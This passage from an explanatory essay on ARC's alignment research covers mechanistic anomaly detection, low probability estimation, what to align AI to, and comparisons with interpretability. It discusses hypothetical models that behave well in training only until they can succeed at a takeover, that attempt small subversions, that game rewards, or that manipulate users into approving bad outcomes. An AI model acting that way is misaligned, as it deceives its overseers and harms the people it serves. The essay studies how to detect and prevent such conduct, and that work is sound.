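The reply works only if the explanation is detailed enough. "The model does whatever gains it power" covers both training and the takeover, but "the model behaves well because it cannot yet succeed" covers only training. ARC's proposed test would search for any partial explanation that covers the trusted data but not the new case, so it should find the more detailed version. That would answer the objection without claiming that the model's underlying goal has changed.

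But the same search can find details that changed for harmless reasons, such as a type of drill that never appeared in training. If people set the program to ignore small differences, it may also miss the model's new belief that it can succeed. Matolcsi thought there might be a way to catch betrayals without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believed there had to be one.

Small attempts at subversion during training are a more serious difficulty. If the model sometimes believed it could get away with something, that belief is already part of the explanation for the trusted data. The program could still leave the belief out if such cases were rarer than the allowance people set for bad reasons. If they were more common, people would have trusted data they shouldn't have.

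By June 2026, ARC had not resolved these questions. Mike Winer wrote in ARC's account of its research that a working version of MAD would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. But he also wrote, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". He had the impression that nobody else at ARC could explain it either, although many of his colleagues still thought it was possible.

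The 2022 procedure depends on checking whether an explanation "accounts for" a new output, and ARC still has no mathematical definition of that phrase. The problem may be solvable even though no one has stated it clearly yet.

### The question of what to align to

Low probability estimation can avoid some of these difficulties because it requires a definition of a catastrophe, but not of a normal reason. But training a model to avoid catastrophes doesn't make it try to do what its operators want. People would also want to use ARC's methods to train for good behaviour, which requires a mathematical function that scores how good an outcome is.

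Winer doubts that anyone can write one directly, since people have long tried to reduce morality to a short list of exact rules. He sees two main alternatives, which people could combine. An AI could leave hard questions to its user's future self, who will have had time to learn more, or it could act on its own guess about what an idealised version of the user would decide. He prefers a modest arrangement in which the AI keeps the user safe and helps them learn about the world according to their current preferences, while leaving open the questions they can't yet answer.

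An AI could then score well by persuading the user that a bad outcome is good, since the user's later judgement would approve of it. Winer describes telling a better world from a persuaded user as "a real technical problem, not a philosophical aside". The ELK report's example of the paperclip advertisement raised the same problem.

Christiano takes roughly the view that ARC can leave this until later, because no scoring function will help if nobody can predict what a model will do. He believes explanations will eventually let researchers reward the causes of an observation, such as the diamond being in the vault, and not just the observation. ARC hasn't worked on this much recently, because he expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck. This order is sensible, but it means ARC could solve its hardest technical problem and still not know how to train an aligned model. Winer says few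 people understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment field well enough to work on the question.

### Whether other work would help more

Most alignment research takes a different approach. Some researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, so that developers can make good behaviour more likely. Others look for parts of a network that people can interpret. Both kinds of work can be useful before anyone has a complete theory. A person who finds where a model represents the belief that it is being tested can use that discovery immediately, even if nobody understands the rest of the network. Someone who learns that one training method produces fewer deceptive models than another can use that finding without explaining any individual model.

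Christiano agrees with much of this. He wants only a small share of alignment work to go to fundamentally new methods like ARC's, as a backup in case the familiar approaches fail together. But he thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work than even the most ambitious interpretability research.

Vaintrob's doubts about ARC's theory of explanation are a reason to disagree with that last judgement, but neither side has a decisive result so far. Jenner suggests comparing them on the current MAD tests, which interpretability should solve quite easily if it is good enough to be useful. People can measure this without agreeing on what understanding means. The quirky models are an obvious place to start, because no detector in the 2025 experiments reliably detected the faulty rule for sentiment in both of them.

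Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of success, which would require meeting three goals. ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods would have to work on models trained on real data, separating what a model has learned about the world from its computational machinery. The explanations would also have to support accurate predictions, including ones that sampling cannot provide.

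He believes that achieving this would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, though he says others shouldn't find it obvious that it would solve the core of the problem. Allowing for the chance of failure and some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This is his own judgement about an organisation he runs, and he hasn't published a calculation that others could check.

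The three goals don't include building a working version of MAD or deciding what to align models to. Christiano said in August 2026 that ARC might discover within six to twelve months that its approach was failing, but he was talking about the technical bet on explanations. ARC could therefore learn by August 2027 that this bet is going well and still be years away from testing whether explanations can make a model aligned.
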